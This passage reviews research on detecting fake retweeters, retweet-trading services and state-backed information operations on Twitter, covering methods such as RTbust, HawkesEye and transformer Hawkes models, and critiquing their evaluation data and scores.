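| Row of triangles | Retweets in sessions of equal length, going back only to the start of each session | Suspicious |
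| Long vertical lines, or a "waterfall" | Repeatedly works far back through a feed | Suspicious |

Droplets appear because Twitter showed the newest posts first. Someone who scrolled and retweeted therefore reached older and older posts. A waterfall is a more extreme version of the same behaviour. A fan who spent several evenings retweeting a singer's old posts could produce one by hand.

RTbust converts each account's activity into a sequence of numbers rather than looking for these shapes directly. For every second of the study period, it records a zero if the account did nothing or, if the account retweeted a post, the time when that post appeared. It then replaces each run of zeros with the run's length, written as a negative number. For example, an account that does nothing for 600 seconds, retweets a post from second 560 and then does nothing for 300 seconds becomes −600, 560, −300.

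A neural network called an autoencoder compresses each of these series into eight numbers. One half of the network, the encoder, produces the numbers, and the other half rebuilds the series from them. Training reduces the rebuilding error, so the encoder has to preserve patterns that recur across accounts. A clustering program then searches for dense groups of accounts with similar numbers. RTbust labels the accounts in these groups as bots and all others as humans. The best results came from groups of more than ten accounts.

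The data covered almost 10 million Italian-language retweets by 1.4 million users between 17 and 30 June 2018. The most active accounts turned out to be openly automated and harmless, so Mazza and colleagues kept only users who averaged between two and 50 retweets a day. This left 63,762 accounts. The researchers labelled about 1,000 of them by hand, 51% as bots and 49% as humans, and used these to compare methods:

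| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTbust with the autoencoder | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Social fingerprinting, which compares sequences of actions | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Calling every account a bot | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RTbust with a simpler compression method | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| RTbust with 12 hand-picked features | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Botometer | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
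| Flagging the accounts that retweet most often | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

RTbust's score of 0.87 is good on a balanced sample and clearly higher than the other methods' scores. The last row shows that the bots in this sample retweeted less often than the humans, so a rule that labels frequent retweeters as bots would have done better by labeling infrequent ones instead.

The method's success depended heavily on the autoencoder. With the same clustering program, the 12 hand-picked features, which included the gaps between retweets, the delays after the original posts and the number of retweeting sessions, did worse than calling every account a bot. The autoencoder may have found patterns that those features miss, but nobody can say what they are because its eight numbers have no clear meaning. The researchers also chose the number of features and the minimum group size by comparing results on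 the labelled accounts, so 0.87 is probably somewhat too high for new data.

The labels are another weak point because they came from human judges, and *RTBUST* cites an earlier finding that human judges recognised only about 24% of sophisticated bots. It also does not report how the researchers chose the 1,000 accounts. A random choice would mean that half of all moderately active Italian retweeters were bots.

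### A car botnet and a singer's army

Among the unlabelled accounts, RTbust found two groups that Mazza and colleagues identified as botnets. One had 44 accounts that retweeted almost only Peugeot Italia, Citroën Italia and a motoring site. None had a real profile picture, and they posted only retweets or images. They tended to retweet the same posts at different times, so a search for simultaneous retweets could have missed them.

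The other group had almost 300 accounts, which almost exclusively retweeted the pop singer Valerio Scanu and an account called @ArmataScanu. Some of them were closely synchronised, and their combined chart had both triangles and waterfalls. These patterns are good evidence of automation, but "armata" is Italian for "army", which suggests an organised fan group. The accounts could have belonged to fans who let software retweet for them, like the Justin Bieber fans in the 2011 study. The researchers did not establish who ran them.

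Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021), in *Characterizing Retweet Bots*, ask how a football fan who uses Twitter only to retweet the club's posts differs from a retweet bot. The program RTbust labels a single such fan human, but a dozen fans with similar habits can form a cluster, and RTbust then labels all of them bots.

### What HawkesEye added

HawkesEye was the first detector of fake retweeters to use a Hawkes process. Dutta, Dutta and colleagues (2020) present it in *HawkesEye* as a response to services that sell and trade retweets, but they count any account as fake if it retweets spam, retweets an abnormal amount in a short time or misuses a trending hashtag. The labels do not show whether anyone bought or traded a retweet.

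The data came from the #DeleteFacebook campaign of March 2018. Three annotators read the timelines of 2,508 retweeters and labelled 507 as fake, according to *Detecting and Reasoning Collusive Activities in Online Media* (Dutta, 2021), a thesis that includes the study. HawkesEye then fitted a Hawkes process to the times of each account's own retweets. In this model, one retweet by an account raises the chance that the same account will soon retweet again, whereas in a cascade model the later reshares come from other people.

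The fit produces two features, a base rate of retweeting and a measure of how strongly earlier retweets affect later ones. The researchers fixed how fast that effect fades, and at the rate they chose, it fades only slightly. They rescaled each account's retweet times to run from 0 to 1 and used the kernel e^(−0.1t), which falls only from 1 to 0.90 over that span. An account's first retweet therefore affects its last one almost as much as its second-to-last does.

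Rescaling also removes information about speed. Twenty evenly spaced retweets produce the same feature values whether they took 20 seconds or nine days, although a burst of retweets within seconds was one of the annotators' reasons for calling an account fake. The two features can still reflect how many retweets an account made and whether they became more frequent.

HawkesEye adds features for the topics of the retweets and gives each account the label of the most similar account in the training data. On equal numbers of fake and genuine retweeters, its F1 was 0.96. With the real proportions, about one fake in five, the results for fakes were much weaker:

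| Features | F1 for fake retweeters |
|---|---|
| Timing and topics | 0.67 |
| Topics only | 0.66 |
| Timing only | 0.42 |
| Calling every account fake | 0.34 |

Adding timing to the topics barely improved detection. The topics had an advantage because the annotators had also used spam words to decide which accounts were fake. The change in proportions alone would have lowered the F1 only to about 0.9, so something else must have contributed to the drop. The mix of accounts in the training data also changed, which may explain part of it.

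### People who trade retweets

Customers of credit services are harder to detect than botnets. Nobody controls them centrally, so each customer retweets when it is convenient, in between retweeting posts they like. Their accounts have real histories and real friends. A customer's own post gets retweets from whichever other customers need credits that day, so two posts by the same customer may have quite different retweeters.

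For *Retweet Us, We Will Retweet You*, Dutta, Chetan and colleagues (2018) opened accounts on four credit services and spent February 2018 retweeting other customers' posts to identify them. Annotators sorted 743 customers into 382 ordinary users, 275 promoters and 86 bots. Twitter had verified 31 of the customers.

The researchers ran ND-Sync on these customers and an equal number of genuine users. Its F1, averaged over the two groups, was 0.57, little better than chance. A summary table in the same paper gives 0.75, with no explanation of the difference. The lower figure fits the researchers' other evidence. The variation in the gaps grew with the duration of the customers' cascades, but stayed about the same regardless of duration in the botnet cascades from the ND-Sync study.

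This result shows that ND-Sync misses traders, but it does not fully test whether their cascades are alike. Customers of the larger service submitted only 1.43 posts each on average. ND-Sync compares all of an author's cascades. For most customers, that meant comparing one or two inflated cascades with many ordinary ones, which would have made the service hard to detect even if its inflated cascades were all alike.

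A classifier with 64 features of profiles, activity and timing reached 0.87 on the same accounts. Dutta and colleagues argue that bot detectors cannot identify traders because traders are human, yet the Botometer score was their most useful single feature, with an F1 of 0.75 on its own. This may be because the genuine users were researchers in machine learning and related fields, and the study left out anyone with more than a million followers. The classifier may partly have learned to tell academics from people who promote giveaways, and its score does not show whether it would recognize a popular singer as genuine.

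Paid retweets leave clearer traces. Dutta bought retweets for test accounts and compared the sellers' accounts with those on credit services. The paid retweets came from a smaller set of accounts that appeared repeatedly. In the network of who retweeted whom, 34% of connected groups of three accounts were closed triangles, compared with 13% for credit services. Paid retweeters also deleted more of their retweets, so a researcher who collects a cascade late may miss the best evidence.

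### Retweets that researchers bought

Buying retweets makes it much easier to label the accounts that sell them. Golbeck set up an account with no followers, posted deliberately dull tweets and ordered 100 retweets for each. Real readers had little reason to share these tweets, so almost any account that retweeted them must have been working for a seller. Elmas and colleagues later examined 862 of these accounts, which Twitter had not suspended, and 5,332 suspended accounts that had retweeted the same posts as known sellers' accounts.

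Both groups support the idea that accounts run by one operator resemble one another. About 70% of the suspended accounts were created on four days in October 2013. Of the 862, 94% were active between March and August 2017, and the number active fell from 379 on 25 August to 17 the next day. Hundreds of independent people would be very unlikely to stop on the same day. Elmas and colleagues also confirmed the RTScope observation that fake retweeters act after similar delays.

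Many of the 862 accounts had belonged to ordinary people before someone hijacked them. At least 33 owners posted that they had been hacked, and one complained of more than 2,000 retweets that would not go away. Accounts like these have human profiles, human friends and years of human posts, so they can easily fool a detector that judges each account separately. An earlier dataset, labelled by a classifier, listed 133 of the 862 as humans and 664 as bots.

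These detectors assume that accounts selling retweets resemble one another and that genuine users do not. The first part therefore holds fairly well for retweets that a seller delivers from its own or hijacked accounts, but poorly for retweets that people trade. The second part is less reliable, as the fan clubs and TechCrunch's subscribers show. Similarity is good evidence that accounts share an operator or a reason to act, but a detector needs other evidence to show that the operator is deceiving anyone.

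### The market since 2020

The later studies used these detectors and their data mainly for comparison. ND-Sync became a benchmark for methods that detect traders, and Elmas and colleagues reused human accounts from the RTbust study in their control group. It is unclear whether any platform adopted the detectors.

Retweets and other reactions are still for sale. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes a test from autumn 2025 in which researchers bought about 100,000 reactions on seven platforms, including 16,025 shares. After five weeks, X had removed 82% of the accounts involved, compared with 22% for Instagram and 4% for TikTok. But after four weeks, 43% of the fake activity on X was still visible, as was all of the fake activity on Bluesky. X published no enforcement reports during the test, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found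 the accounts by their timing, their connections or something else.

In the same report, an analysis by the company Cyabra found that newer fake accounts use AI-generated text and images to join real conversations, while older spam bots relied on volume. Operators can also divide a campaign into small actions by many accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend that platforms look at timing, relationships between accounts and activity across whole conversations. A group detector such as RTbust could still catch accounts that write convincingly if they reshare on a common schedule, but it would have little data to analyze if each account reshared only once or twice.

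## State-backed accounts identified by their cascades

Sellers of retweets only need to make a customer look popular, but governments that run fake accounts usually also want real people to react, for example with anger at an opponent. In *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes*, a 2023 conference paper, Kong and colleagues hypothesized that the reactions an operation seeks will reveal it. Their classifier sorted accounts into ordinary users and operatives of Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the four classes) of 0.987. This is the strongest numerical result for identifying accounts by their cascades.

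### Recovering the missing retweets

Researchers rarely had complete cascades from Twitter. One of its data streams contained only about 1% of public tweets, and another left out tweets on popular subjects. But the record of every retweet included a running total of how often people had retweeted the original. For two successive recorded tweets in a cascade,

missing retweets = later total − earlier total − 1

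Suppose a sample of Ana's cascade contains only her post, Dev's reshare and Fay's reshare. Dev's record shows a total of 3, so two people reshared the post before him. Fay's shows 5, so one person reshared it between Dev and her. The model receives the cascade as five entries:

| Entry | Start | Length | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's post | 0 seconds | an instant | 1 |
| Gap | 0 seconds | 130 seconds | 2 |
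| Dev's reshare | 130 seconds | an instant | 1 |
| Gap | 130 seconds | 410 seconds | 1 |
| Fay's reshare | 540 seconds | an instant | 1 |

Statisticians call data interval-censored when they contain the number of events in each interval but not the exact times, like a hospital's daily admissions. Rizoiu, Soen and colleagues (2022), in *Interval-censored Hawkes processes*, developed a way to fit Hawkes models to such counts. Kong and colleagues extended it to cascades that mix counts with exact times, using the log-likelihood

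log L = (sum of log ξ(t) over recorded events) + (sum of c log Ξ over gaps with missing events) − (sum of Ξ over all gaps)

Here ξ(t) is the expected rate of events at time t, Ξ is the model's expected number of events in a gap, and c is the number of events missing from that gap. If nothing is missing, the middle term disappears, leaving the ordinary Hawkes likelihood. If only counts are available, the first term disappears.

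### From cascades to accounts

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, replaces the fixed memory kernel and learns from the data how much each earlier entry should affect the expected rate. The program converts each entry's start time into a list of sines and cosines, then scales the list according to the entry's length and number of events. The transformer turns each whole cascade into a list of numbers, and the program combines the lists from all of an account's cascades into one.

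Training by contrast makes these lists useful for recognising accounts. The program randomly splits one account's cascades into two halves and computes a list for each. It then adjusts the network so that the two halves become more similar to each other and less similar to halves from other accounts:

loss = −log [e^(s/τ) / (sum of the same expression over comparisons with all accounts' halves)]

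where s is the similarity of the two halves and τ is a constant that controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. This step requires no labels, so the researchers could first train the network on 882 million cascades from 2016 about YouTube videos. They then trained it on labelled accounts to predict the four classes.

Kong and colleagues tested how missing data affects the method by simulating 20,000 cascades, half from a Hawkes process with a power-law kernel and half from one with an exponential kernel. They divided each half into 20 groups of 500 cascades and deleted events at random, keeping only the counts. On a t-SNE map, the two kinds of group remained almost perfectly separate even with 90% of the events missing, so counts can preserve a lot of information when a group has hundreds of cascades. But the simulation removed the same share of events from both kinds of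 group, and real data may be missing different shares for operatives and ordinary users.

### 32,486 accounts

The data on operatives came from an archive of tweets, posted between November 2010 and August 2020, by accounts that Twitter had removed and linked to governments. Kong and colleagues chose the three countries with the most accounts and the highest activity. The archive contains nothing by ordinary users, and when Twitter suspended an operative, other people's retweets of that account disappeared too. To recover some of those retweets, the researchers looked up the operatives' tweets in a stored copy of the 1% stream.

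They treated every account in these cascades that Twitter had not removed as an ordinary user. They then sampled 10,000 of these accounts, matching the distribution of the operatives' follower counts, and collected the cascades the sampled accounts had taken part in.

Matching the two groups by follower count improves on the COVID-19 map and the debate study, where bots and people could have very different audiences. A classifier cannot separate these operatives from ordinary users just because one group has more followers. Both groups had also taken part in some of the same cascades, so they shared at least some interests. However, the groups were matched only on followers and not on how often they posted, and an account with 500 followers may post twice a year or 50 times a day.

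The researchers trained the classifier on half of the accounts and tested it on the other half. They compared it with the dual mixture model and with an earlier transformer that uses only the recorded times, and also tried all the models on YouTube videos and news publishers:

| Model | YouTube categories | News publishers | State-backed accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual mixture model | 0.488 | 0.675 | 0.968 |
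| Earlier transformer | 0.469 | 0.823 | 0.983 |
| New model without missing counts | 0.495 | 0.840 | 0.985 |
| New model | 0.499 | – | 0.987 |
| New model, trained first on 2016 data | 0.503 | 0.853 | 0.987 |

The news data had no missing retweets, which explains the dash. On state-backed accounts, the counts of missing retweets added 0.002 and the extra training data added nothing.

The dual mixture model's score is the most surprising because the model did poorly on news publishers but almost perfectly on state-backed accounts. Something about these accounts must be easy to detect even without a neural network. Simple summaries might have worked about as well. In the group's 2020 study, they scored 0.872 on the news data, compared with 0.853 for the new model. Kong and colleagues do not report the same comparison for state-backed accounts.

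As with bot detectors, the score also depends on how common the targets are. About 69% of the accounts in this test were operatives. If only one account in 1,000 were, a classifier that found 99% of operatives and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary users would flag about ten ordinary users for every operative.

### How much reaction the data contain

The data include 22,845,053 tweets in 19,476,766 cascades, or 1.17 recorded tweets per cascade, so at least 82.7% of the cascades contain only one recorded tweet. These cascades can't be used to measure how quickly people reacted, because there is no gap between tweets to measure. The formula for missing retweets can't be applied to them either, because it requires two recorded tweets.

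The 1% stream makes this hard to avoid. If 20 ordinary people retweeted an operative's post, there is an 82% chance that none of those retweets is in the stream. The remaining cascades still provide a fair amount of data, about 100 tweets per account, not counting the first tweet in each cascade. But many of these may be by other operatives, since the archive includes all of their retweets and the stream includes only a small sample of everyone else's.

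Each account's group of cascades also mixes reactions to the account's posts with its own resharing habits. The group includes every cascade the account took part in, whether it wrote the post or reshared it. If Fay reshares 600 posts and writes none, her group contains all 600 cascades but no reactions to posts of her own. The classifier may be identifying her by what she reshares and how soon.

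An account's own activity can be enough to identify it as state-backed. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, used only the times of each account's actions and whether each action was a post, reply or repost. On Twitter, this separated Internet Research Agency operatives from ordinary users with an AUC of 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen operative scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary user, so guessing gives 0.5.

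Much of the difference was that the agency's accounts were most active during Moscow office hours, on both Reddit and Twitter. A model trained only on the hours of Twitter activity reached an AUC of up to 0.92 on Reddit. Iranian operatives kept similar hours, and a model trained on them also identified the Russian accounts on Reddit fairly well. The signal therefore partly reflects office hours, which many honest organisations would also keep.

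Testing the original hypothesis would require comparing two classifiers, one given only the cascades that each account started, with the account's own reshares removed, and the other given only the account's own actions. Kong and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so their result does not show whether the reactions helped.

### Different routes for operatives and ordinary users

The operatives' tweets came from Twitter's archive, which could not have supplied those of ordinary users. The paper describes repeating the collection steps for ordinary users but does not specify where those users' own tweets came from. If they came from the 1% stream, the two groups would look different even with identical behavior.

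Suppose three operatives retweet one post and three ordinary users retweet another. The archive contains all three of the operatives' retweets, but a 1% sample has only a one-in-a-million chance of containing all three of the ordinary users' retweets. Operatives would have larger recorded cascades, and even the dual mixture model could use this difference, because its branching factor depends on cascade size. A classifier would score very well by learning which accounts had more complete records.

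This cannot explain the whole result. For four F1 scores to average 0.987, each must be at least 0.948, so the classifier also distinguished the three countries' operatives from one another, even though their tweets all came from the same archive. But the countries' operations differed in language and audience, and perhaps in when they were active, so telling a Russian operative from a Saudi one is a different task from recognising an operative among ordinary users.

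The random split may also have helped the classifier. If 40 operatives retweeted the same post, its cascade would be in all 40 accounts' groups, with about 20 of those accounts in the training half and 20 in the test half. The classifier could then recognise cascades it had already seen. Kong and colleagues do not report keeping shared cascades out of the test half. They also do not report reducing the operatives' records to the 1% stream, which would be the most direct check on the difference in completeness.

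Datasets in this field often have longer records for one group of accounts than for another. In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) published ordinary users' tweets to accompany those from 26 state-backed campaigns. They warn that operatives' timelines can cover years, while those of ordinary users are much shorter. In the Armenian campaign, 31 operatives average 2,354 posts each, and 1,767 ordinary users average 39. Counting posts would separate most of the operatives from the ordinary users, but only because of how the researchers collected the data.

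The cross-platform study may have the same weakness. Its Internet Research Agency accounts on Twitter had about 2,500 recorded actions each, compared with 117 for ordinary users. If the ordinary users' records are incomplete, the gaps between their actions look longer than they were. The pace of posting separated operatives from ordinary users on Twitter with an AUC of at least 0.93. On Reddit, against ordinary users with a similar range of activity, it did no better than guessing. The agency may have worked differently on Reddit, but the sparse records for ordinary Twitter users could also explain some of the difference.

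To make the records comparable, *Beyond Content* shortened ordinary Reddit users' histories to match those of 99 Russian operatives. Its best model still reached a macro-F1 of 0.949 using the accounts' own actions, and a simpler model reached 0.914 using only the first three actions. Operatives often began by starting several threads, whereas new users more often replied to existing ones. Some differences therefore remain when the histories are equally long, but they are in the accounts' own behaviour rather than in how other people react to it.

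Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs*, took both 342 Russian operatives and 1,981 ordinary users from the same set of tweets about the 2016 US election. Their classifier used the order in which each account posted, retweeted, replied and received reactions, but not the time between these events. Its F1 was 0.90 on these accounts and 0.82 on operatives and ordinary users from a collection about the 2020 election.

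These scores are good but well below 0.987. The model, accounts and task also differed, so the lower scores do not prove that different collection routes inflated Kong and colleagues' result. They are probably a better guide to performance when both groups' records are equally incomplete.

### Three groups of Russian accounts

Kong and colleagues also used their model to look for divisions among the operatives. On a t-SNE map, the Russian accounts formed at least three clusters. The researchers set the number of clusters by eye, used a clustering program to draw the boundaries, and then read the tweets:

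| Cluster | Language | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russian | National news and praise for Vladimir Putin and Russian products |
| 2 | Russian | Regional news and conservative opinions |
| 3 | Russian, then mainly English | Inspirational quotes, popular culture and false stories |

Clusters 2 and 3 both became much more active on 18 and 19 July 2014, just after a Russian military missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. Both posted many tweets blaming Ukraine. Cluster 3 then switched to English, and in September its accounts spread a hoax about an explosion at a chemical plant in Louisiana. Kong and colleagues suggest that the clusters were separate units, such as different troll farms, that worked together for major events.

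To check that the clusters were meaningful, the researchers compared the hashtags of every pair of accounts, dividing the number both had used by the number either had used. This ratio averaged 0.133 for pairs of Russian accounts in the same cluster and 0.064 for pairs in different clusters. Saudi and Iranian accounts also had more hashtags in common within clusters.

The check is not fully independent, because operatives who retweet the same posts share both the cascades that bring them together on the map and the hashtags in those posts. Language could have a similar effect, since Russian-speaking and English-speaking audiences use different hashtags and are awake at different hours. The bursts of similar messages on the same days are better evidence of coordination, but they do not show how many organisations were involved, since one office could easily have had both a Russian desk and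 an English one.

### Campaigns that the classifier has not seen

Kong and colleagues trained and tested their model on operations from the same countries. A platform would want to find unknown operations, which may look quite different. Retweets made up 86% of posts in the Serbian campaign that Twitter disclosed in 2020, but 14% of posts from accounts that Twitter linked in 2021 to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. A classifier trained on the Serbian accounts would have few retweets to analyze in the Russian ones.

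Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, measured how much less accurate detectors are on new campaigns. They trained the detectors on 12 campaigns from Twitter's archive and held back eight others. The ordinary users posted about similar topics to the operatives and were about as active. Each test set had equal numbers of both, so guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.5.

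Minici, Luceri and colleagues (2024) designed IOHunter, a detector that combines the text of posts with networks of accounts that share the same material. They consider detection across operations inherently difficult because operations differ in language and in how they coordinate.

| What the detector uses | Campaigns like those in training | Later campaigns by a known state | Campaigns by a new state |
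|---|---|---|---|
| How posts spread | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Text | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Similarity between accounts | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Text and similarity (IOHunter) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The detector that used only the spread of posts was nearly useless against accounts backed by a new state, although it did slightly better than the one that used text. Detectors that compared accounts with each other kept much more of their accuracy. The spread detector was an older neural network. Tian and Rizoiu did not include the model of Kong and colleagues, even though Rizoiu had helped develop it. That model might do better, but a near-perfect score on familiar campaigns is not evidence that it would.

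*Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (2024) reports a more optimistic result. Its detector, trained only on the Internet Research Agency accounts that Twitter disclosed in October 2018, found 24,247 of 25,667 accounts from other campaigns, or 94%. It wrongly flagged 11 of 629 ordinary accounts. But it combined several signals, including the applications that accounts used to post, so the result does not show that cascades alone can identify accounts from other campaigns. Some of those campaigns also had too few accounts for the detector to learn from, including one with only three.

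Even a signal that carries over to a new platform may need a new threshold. In their cross-platform study, Tian and Rizoiu chose a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary Reddit users. On Twitter, the same threshold flagged 99% of ordinary users. So a score can still rank accounts usefully on a new platform even when the old threshold no longer works for deciding whom to flag. Setting a new one requires a reliable sample of ordinary users from that platform.

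A detector can avoid depending on past campaigns by learning what ordinary activity looks like and flagging whatever departs from it. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) does this by modelling the timing of accounts' own actions. The accounts used for training include undiscovered operatives, so the model may treat their behaviour as normal. The method therefore uses a language model's assessment to adjust the scores, but this makes detection depend on content, which cascades had the advantage of avoiding.

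Researchers have also continued to use interval-censored data for forecasting. *Before It's Too Late* (2025) uses data from a post's first 15 to 30 minutes to predict how much engagement it will get. Such a forecast could help a platform decide which posts to check first, whoever is behind them.

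## Coordinated accounts in the 2019 UK election and in state campaigns

An account can be both coordinated and influential. A party leader's account, for example, may be both if it reshares the same campaign posts as the party's candidates. How much the two groups overlap in a study depends largely on how the researchers identified the coordinated accounts. The UK general election of December 2019 is a good example because several studies have used the same Twitter data and built on one another's labels.

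### Linking accounts that reshare the same posts

Researchers usually find coordinated accounts by building a co-reshare network, which links two accounts if they reshared the same posts. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, built one from 11.3 million tweets posted in the month before the vote. They started with the 1% of users who had retweeted the most, 10,782 accounts that made 44% of all the retweets.

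The researchers call these heavy resharers "superspreaders", though they may have hardly any audience of their own. Other studies use the word for people whose posts spread widely.

Each account becomes a list of the posts it retweeted. Rarely retweeted posts get a higher weight, because two strangers are far more likely to have a viral post in common than an obscure one. The similarity of two accounts is

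similarity = (sum over shared posts of weight 1 × weight 2) / (length of list 1 × length of list 2)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Suppose two accounts each retweet one popular post with a weight of 1 and one obscure post with a weight of 5. If they have only the popular post in common, their similarity is 1/26, or 0.04. If they have only the obscure one in common, it is 25/26, or 0.96. Timing plays no part, so two people who retweet a post three weeks apart are as similar as two who retweet it in the same second.

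Nizzoli and colleagues then removed links that were not statistically meaningful, leaving 276,775, and grouped the accounts with a clustering program. They repeated the clustering with stricter and stricter thresholds to see which groups stayed intact.

The program found seven coordinated communities. Four were Conservative supporters, Labour supporters, Scottish National Party supporters and people promoting tactical voting. The other three were much smaller: campaigners for women affected by a higher pension age, opponents of a tax measure called the loan charge, and accounts attacking Labour over antisemitism. The small groups were the most strongly coordinated. The Conservative community included some of the most influential accounts in the election, such as @BorisJohnson and @Conservatives. Botometer scores hardly changed with the degree of coordination.

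### From communities to labels

Nizzoli and colleagues avoided dividing accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, needed such a division to study how coordinated accounts spread posts. They kept the strongest 1% of links and labelled the accounts at either end as coordinated, which gave them 1,192 of 205,277 retweeters. This rule would label some accounts as coordinated in any data, even if everyone acted independently, because there is always a strongest 1%.

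They then selected 49,331 tweets that at least one coordinated account had retweeted but none had written. Coordinated accounts can therefore appear in these cascades only as resharers. The sample excludes any post by a politician with a coordinated account, even if thousands of people retweeted it.

Cinelli and colleagues used follower links to rebuild each tweet's path, attributing each retweet to the most recent earlier sharer whom the retweeter followed. Retweeters who followed none of the earlier accounts remained unconnected. In these trees, coordinated accounts averaged 1.26 steps from the tweet's author, compared with 1.56 for other accounts. They also retweeted sooner, after 259 minutes on average versus 354 for the others.

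Cinelli and colleagues argue that these differences reflect more than high activity, because every account in the study was a superspreader. But at most 10,782 of the 205,277 retweeters could have been superspreaders. The comparison was therefore mostly between very active users and less active ones, and someone who spends all day on Twitter will see most posts sooner.

An average of 0.61 accounts retweeted directly from each coordinated account, compared with 0.53 for the others. The paper reports this difference as significant, but the coordinated average typically varied by about 0.12 when the researchers resampled the data, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

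### Counting the ordinary users reached

Di Marco and colleagues used the same cascades in 2026 to measure how well placed the coordinated accounts were. Their measure is

influence = sum over coordinated accounts of (ordinary accounts that reshared directly from them)

They divide this by the highest score that the same number of coordinated accounts could have achieved anywhere in the tree.

In Ana's cascade, Ben reshared from Ana, Chloe from Ben, Dev and Eli from Chloe, and Fay from Eli. If two of the six accounts are coordinated, the possible scores include:

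| Coordinated accounts | Ordinary accounts reached directly | Score | Share of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Chloe | Ben, Dev, Eli | 3 | 100% |
| Chloe and Eli | Dev, Fay | 2 | 67% |
| Dev and Eli | Fay | 1 | 33% |
| Dev and Fay | none | 0 | 0% |

For large trees, a program finds the best placement by working from the tips towards the author. At each account, it stores two sets of best scores for that branch, one assuming the account is coordinated and one assuming it is not. Each set has scores for zero, one, two or more coordinated accounts in the branch. The program then combines the branches, adding 1 wherever an ordinary account sits directly below a coordinated one.

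Unlike the influence score from the 2016 debate study, this measure ignores indirect effects. If Ben is coordinated, he gets credit for Chloe's reshare but not for those of the three people who reshared after her. Indirect effects can be large. In one UK cascade of 911 accounts, Cinelli and colleagues found that 82% of the ordinary resharers were directly or indirectly downstream of a coordinated account.

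Di Marco and colleagues analysed 4,116 of the cascades, each with at least 15 accounts and at least one coordinated account. They left out cascades with a connected part of more than 4,000 accounts. Coordinated accounts came close to the best possible score mainly in small cascades. In larger cascades with more coordinated accounts, they often reached only about 10% of that score.

This figure probably understates how well the coordinated accounts were placed, because the best placement can include the author's position, which no coordinated account could hold in these data. Suppose 90 people reshare directly from the author, one of them, a coordinated account, brings in nine more, and no other resharer brings in anyone. The coordinated account is in the best position open to a resharer, but its score is 9 out of a possible 90, or 10%.

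Random placement is a fairer comparison. Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades*, shuffled the labels ten times within each cascade. The real scores had almost the same distribution as the random ones. The divergence between them was 0.097, where 0 means identical, compared with 4.278 for a near-optimal placement. Coordinated accounts reached about as many ordinary users as randomly chosen accounts in the same cascades would have. This is better evidence of limited influence than the 10% figure.

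### Simulated spread in state campaigns

For state-backed campaigns, Di Marco and colleagues used the collection published by Seckin and colleagues, where the coordinated accounts are operatives the platform had identified. Without cascade data, they built a retweet network for each campaign, with an arrow from each author to everyone who had retweeted them. They removed weak links and kept the largest connected part. Nineteen networks had at least 100 accounts and at least one operative. The share of operatives ranged from seven of 10,141 accounts in one Russian campaign to 140 of 275 in a Spanish one.

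The researchers simulated how a post spreads in the 16 networks with at least 500 accounts. All the operatives start with the post. Each account that receives it has one chance to pass it along each outgoing arrow, with a 30% probability of success, and the simulation ends when no new account receives it. The operatives' influence is the average number of accounts that end up with the post.

They compared this with the same number of starting accounts chosen at random, and with the same number from the network's core. A program finds the core by repeatedly removing the accounts with the fewest links, and the accounts removed last are the most central.

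Random starting accounts usually did worst. In most of the Iranian campaigns, and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, the operatives reached more accounts than the core did. They generally did less well relative to the core in the campaigns from Russia, China and Thailand. The number of operatives did not explain these differences, as its correlation with their performance relative to the core was 0.14 (p = 0.61). The ranking of the three strategies stayed largely the same when the researchers varied the probability of passing on a post from 10% to 90%.

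Operatives can reach more accounts than the core without being in the best possible positions. Core accounts are often linked to one another and to the same neighbours, so many of them may reach the same people. The totals also include the starting accounts, which makes the operatives and the core look more alike. In the United Arab Emirates network, 2,148 of 5,875 accounts were operatives, so any starting set of that size is counted as reaching 37% of the network before the post spreads.

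Di Marco and colleagues describe the results as estimates of "structural diffusion potential", or how far a post could travel from the operatives' positions in the network. The simulation gives every link the same strength and leaves out the order of events, the content of posts and the platform's ranking of the feed. The UK analysis counts reshares that happened, although their paths are guesses.

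To check whether the results differed because the methods did, Di Marco and colleagues extracted one tree from each of these networks, starting from the account that could reach the most others, and applied the UK measure to it. Most trees scored close to the best possible, including those for Cuba, Ecuador and the United Arab Emirates, which contained many operatives. The researchers conclude that the two methods agree, and suggest that the UK accounts may have been ineffective or poorly identified.

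Another possible explanation is that an operative could be at the root of one of these trees, whereas a coordinated account could never be at the root of a UK cascade. The trees also combine retweets of different posts, so they don't necessarily show the path of any single post.

### Coordinated resharers and the authors they promote

Efstratiou, Russo and Luceri (2026), in *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication*, identified influential and coordinated accounts separately in tweets about COVID-19 research. They labelled 764 accounts as influential for writing many tweets that each received many retweets, and 306 as coordinated for repeatedly retweeting the same posts within the same 30-minute periods.

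Influential accounts had far more followers than other users, while coordinated accounts had about as many as other users. About 59% of the coordinated accounts only retweeted in this discussion. The study does not report how many accounts belonged to both groups.

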